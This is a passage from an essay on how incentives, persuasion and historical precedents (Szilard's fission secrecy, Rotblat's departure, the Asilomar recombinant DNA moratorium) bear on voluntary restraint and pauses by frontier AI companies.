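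Babcock and Loewenstein also studied pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Union leaders and board presidents each listed towns they considered comparable to their own. The unions chose towns with high salaries and the boards chose towns with low ones. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* reports that lists with little overlap strongly predicted a strike. Some negotiators may have chosen their towns tactically, and bad labour relations might have caused both the different lists and the strikes.

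A simple exercise greatly reduced the bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) asked 23 of 49 pairs of business students to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Only one of those pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. The gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award was under $5,000 with the exercise and about $22,000 without it. In earlier research, telling people about the bias had not worked, because they thought it affected their opponents but not themselves.

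The study was small, and some students may have taken the instruction as a hint to settle. But an AI company could test the exercise for almost nothing. Before a random half of its release decisions, each executive would write down the strongest reasons to think the model is unsafe. The company would then compare how often executives asked for more tests with and without the exercise. Rivals negotiating a joint slowdown could each list the weaknesses in their own claim to be the careful company.

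The timing experiment also suggests that people should judge evidence before they know what they want it to show. Companies can do this by setting limits on dangerous capabilities before they have a model that might exceed them, as OpenAI did with the hacking limit that led to its August pause. But a company can later rewrite its own limits, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause even if other companies did not, whereas the negotiators in the experiment could not change a judge's award they disliked.

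### Meals, sales visits and prescriptions

Small gifts to doctors can be associated with differences in what they prescribe. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) covers 279,669 American doctors and 63,524 payments connected with four brand-name drugs. Meals made up 95 per cent of the payments and cost less than $20 on average. Doctors who had received a single meal promoting a drug prescribed it more often, relative to its alternatives, than doctors who had received none.

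| Drug | Average share of prescriptions in its class | Odds ratio after one meal | What this would mean for an average doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (cholesterol) | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol (blood pressure) | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan (blood pressure) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine (depression) | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

For a rarely used drug, an odds ratio as large as 2.18 amounts to less than one extra prescription in a hundred. The figures in the last column are rough conversions, made by applying each odds ratio to the average share.

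DeJong and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't show that meals cause prescriptions. Sales representatives may invite doctors who already like a drug. The prescribing data also covered all of 2013, while the payment data covered only August to December, so many of the prescriptions came before the meals.

Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, came closer to showing a cause by following the same doctors over time. Doctors prescribed more of a drug in the months just after its maker paid them, and there was no sign that their prescribing was diverging from that of unpaid doctors before the payment. The harm to patients seems to have been limited, since paid doctors switched to cheaper generic versions as quickly as unpaid doctors did, and the quality of the drugs they chose hardly changed. But because payments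 often come with a sales pitch, the rise could reflect gratitude, which is an incentive, or persuasion by the sales representative.

Ian Larkin and colleagues compared 2,126 doctors at 19 American teaching hospitals that restricted drug company sales visits between 2006 and 2012 with 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere. Under the restrictions, the market share of promoted drugs fell by 1.67 percentage points and that of drugs without such promotion rose by 0.84, according to *How limiting pharmaceutical rep sales visits influences physician prescribing* (Becker's ASC Review). The changes were statistically significant at only nine of the 19 hospitals. Psychiatric News (2017) reports that eight of the 11 hospitals with stricter policies saw significant changes.

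The comparison with other doctors rules out national trends as the explanation, but a hospital that restricts visits may be changing its prescribing in other ways. An editorial published with the study warned that doctors who lose contact with sales staff may lose a source of information about new drugs.

AI company employees' shares are a much larger incentive than a free meal, and they are most of what many employees own, so a company can't remove them as easily as a hospital can turn away a drug salesman. The studies of doctors apply better to outsiders who judge AI companies. An evaluator might receive free computing power, early access to a model or the prospect of a job, and a journalist might get an interview. Such favours could influence someone who would be offended by a bribe. Someone other than the company could pay embedded evaluators, and the evaluators could agree not to own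 shares in the company or work for it for two years afterwards. Unlike prescriptions, their judgements don't go into a public database where researchers could look for bias.

### What people will give up for work they value

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern measured how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to do science. He surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral training and looking for jobs. He compared offers made to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which would make comparisons between people misleading. Employers that let researchers publish their results offered roughly a quarter less pay than employers that didn't.

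Suppose a biologist turns down a $100,000 salary from a company that doesn't let her publish and accepts $75,000 from one that does. She has given up $25,000 a year, but some of that is an investment, since publications may earn her a better job later. Stern's sample was also small. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach later found, in *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, that young researchers differ widely in how much they would give up to publish.

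It isn't clear how this would scale to the pay at frontier companies, because Stern's biologists never faced amounts that could show whether they would give up a fixed share of their income or a fixed sum. An AI researcher who would give up a quarter of any income to do safer work would sacrifice $11 million of a $44 million shareholding, which was the average at Anthropic's offering price. If she would give up at most $25,000 a year, almost any competing offer would change her mind, let alone the offers of more than $100 million that Meta has made.

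People may also demand extra pay for work they consider wrong. *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber, 2020) found in labour-market data that jobs people regard as immoral paid more than otherwise similar jobs. That is only a correlation, since such jobs may also be unpleasant or insecure in ways the data don't capture. The researchers therefore set up a small labour market in a laboratory and varied whether the work was immoral. Immoral work again paid more, and the people who minded it least were the most likely to end up doing it.

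These results connect persuasion, incentives and selection. In an invented example, a company needs 50 engineers and 100 are qualified. Sixty have no objection to the work, and the other 40 would want an extra $100,000 a year to do it. The company can fill every post from the 60 and pay nothing extra. If a campaign persuades 20 of the 60 to share the objection, only 40 engineers without an objection remain, so the company must pay the extra to fill its last ten posts. If it has to pay everybody the same, its costs rise by $5 million a year. But 40 of its 50 engineers still have no objection, so a survey of its staff would make the campaign look like a failure.

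High pay at AI companies doesn't prove that engineers find the work immoral, because their skills are scarce and the companies expect enormous profits. Many employees also consider their work good for the world and might accept lower pay to do it. A company that convinces recruits it is more careful than its competitors may therefore attract more cautious staff and pay them less.

### Szilard and the secrecy of fission

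Physicists tried to restrain themselves in 1939, when they realised that splitting uranium nuclei might lead to an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had done this the previous December. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that if each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it could cause an explosive chain reaction. He feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and on 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists might stop publishing on the subject.

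Fellow refugees such as Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner agreed quickly. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question at Columbia University, was much harder to convince. Szilard later recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, put the chance at about 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if it may kill you. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he accepted the majority's view. In March he and Szilard asked a journal to hold back papers showing that fission releases neutrons.

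Their restraint lasted a few weeks. Joliot-Curie's team had already sent its neutron results to *Nature*, which published them on 18 March. Szilard's friends cabled Europe to propose a wider agreement. British physicists were sympathetic, but Joliot-Curie refused, partly because an American laboratory had released related results. On 22 April his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Within days, physicists in Germany wrote to the authorities about nuclear energy and explosives.

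Szilard tried again in 1940, with more success. Fermi had measured how well graphite would work in a reactor, and he reluctantly kept the result secret. The physicist Gregory Breit then organised a committee to which American journals sent sensitive papers before publication. By the middle of that year much of Europe was at war or under occupation, so American physicists no longer needed to persuade their colleagues in Paris, and publishing results that could help Germany had become harder to defend. The voluntary system lasted until the government's bomb project absorbed the work and imposed military secrecy.

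German physicists wrongly concluded in 1941 that graphite would not work and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's unpublished result might have corrected them. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, since some Germans suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped appearing and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

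Secrecy required the physicists to give up little beyond credit for their discoveries, which they could claim after the war, and it did not slow their own work. Szilard helped write Albert Einstein's August 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to support uranium research, then worked on the first reactor. He wanted to keep a dangerous technology from a rival. An AI company that stops publishing its methods may likewise reduce the risk from careless competitors, but it has not accepted any delay in its own work.

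### Joseph Rotblat leaves

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, shows how scientists acted when their reason for building it disappeared. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its bomb programme, and he left Los Alamos. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

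American security officers suspected him of spying, and he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He returned to Britain, moved into medical physics, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 for his work against nuclear weapons. His departure had no visible effect on the project, which tested a bomb about seven months later, so his *s* in the decision rule was close to zero.

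In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat explained why other scientists had stayed. They most often cited scientific curiosity. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they argued about its use, some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed most had no moral qualms about the work. Hardly any of them stood to get rich, so equity can't be the only thing that keeps AI developers at work.

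Present-day employees have an advantage over Rotblat, whom secrecy kept from influencing anyone. Jacob Coxon could explain himself to millions of people the same day. Rotblat also acted alone, while the Google employees who opposed Project Maven acted together. But his case gives some reason to doubt people who say they will stop once a rival is no longer a threat, because almost all his colleagues carried on after the German threat disappeared.

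### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Molecular biologists held back for longer. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from an animal tumour virus into a bacterium related to strains that live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment when other biologists objected that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people.

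In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson and David Baltimore, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would copy the DNA of animal viruses in bacteria. The letter carried unusual weight because several signatories did this work themselves and were giving up their lead. Most other biology could continue, including much research with recombinant DNA.

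The moratorium lasted about seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it. It ended in February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the danger, such as sealed cabinets and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They said scientists should not yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

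Argument persuaded many biologists to wait, but some of their agreement came from incentives. Lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they could be liable if an experiment made a laboratory worker ill, and accounts of the meeting describe the warning as sobering. Many also feared that politicians would impose stricter rules if scientists didn't make their own.

By waiting seven months, the scientists lost some time and perhaps a few discoveries. Hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet, although Stanford applied for a patent on it during the moratorium. Compliance became harder as profits came closer. In 1977 a university team in San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material. Genentech, founded in 1976, took no NIH money and was not bound by the rules. It used a synthetic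 version of the human insulin gene, to which the strictest precautions did not apply.

The feared epidemic never came, and the NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s as evidence accumulated. Watson came to regard the moratorium as a mistake, though nobody knew in 1974 that the bacteria would prove harmless. AI developers who remember Asilomar as a false alarm may draw the same conclusion. Berg remained proud of Asilomar, but in 2008 he wrote in *Nature* that it would be harder to repeat, because most of the biologists in 1975 worked for public institutions and could speak freely, while many now work for companies.

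### How the conditions compare

| Condition | Fission papers, 1939 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | A few laboratories in three countries | Biologists in many laboratories, led by a small group | About seven companies in the US and China |
| Money at stake | Almost none | Little, but growing | Billions of dollars a month |
| How long restraint held | A few weeks | About seven months | 11 days to two weeks for OpenAI's finished pauses |
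| How others could detect a breach | The paper would appear | The paper would appear | The model might never leave the company |
| What ended it | A rival published | Scientists agreed on precautions | OpenAI repaired its security |

The number of participants may be the smallest obstacle to an agreement on AI. Far more biologists had to refrain from experiments in 1974 than there are frontier companies now, and the fission agreement failed even though it involved only a handful of laboratories. Joliot-Curie owed Szilard nothing and had a discovery ready to publish. The biologists mostly shared journals, funders and a professional community whose disapproval could harm a career. Companies in the United States and China have far fewer such ties.

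The financial stakes are a sharper difference between AI and both histories. A physicist or biologist who waited risked losing credit for a discovery, while a frontier company that waits might lose customers for good. In the terms Askell and colleagues use for cooperation between companies, the biologists had low exposure (they would lose little if someone else cheated) and low advantage (they would gain little by cheating). Frontier companies have high exposure, and their advantage from cheating could be enormous.

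Neither agreement had inspectors, and neither needed them much, because scientists earned their reward by publishing. Anyone who profited from a forbidden experiment would have had to reveal it. An AI company, however, can profit from a better model without revealing how it was made, and can use the model internally to build the next one. Large training runs need data centres that are hard to hide, and outsiders can measure a data centre's electricity supply. But they can't tell from that whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers, so a joint pause would need inspectors inside the data centres.

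The AI pauses in the table also had a narrower purpose. OpenAI stopped for days or weeks to fix particular faults, whereas Amodei wants one or two extra years for alignment research. The biologists knew from the start that a meeting would review their moratorium, and they could name precautions that would let them resume. A pause in AI would be easier to accept if it had similar conditions for ending, but researchers don't yet agree on what would make a much more capable model safe. The NIH could also withhold grants from anyone who broke its rules. Frontier companies don't depend on grants, so a government would need another way to enforce a pause, such as controlling their supply of advanced chips.
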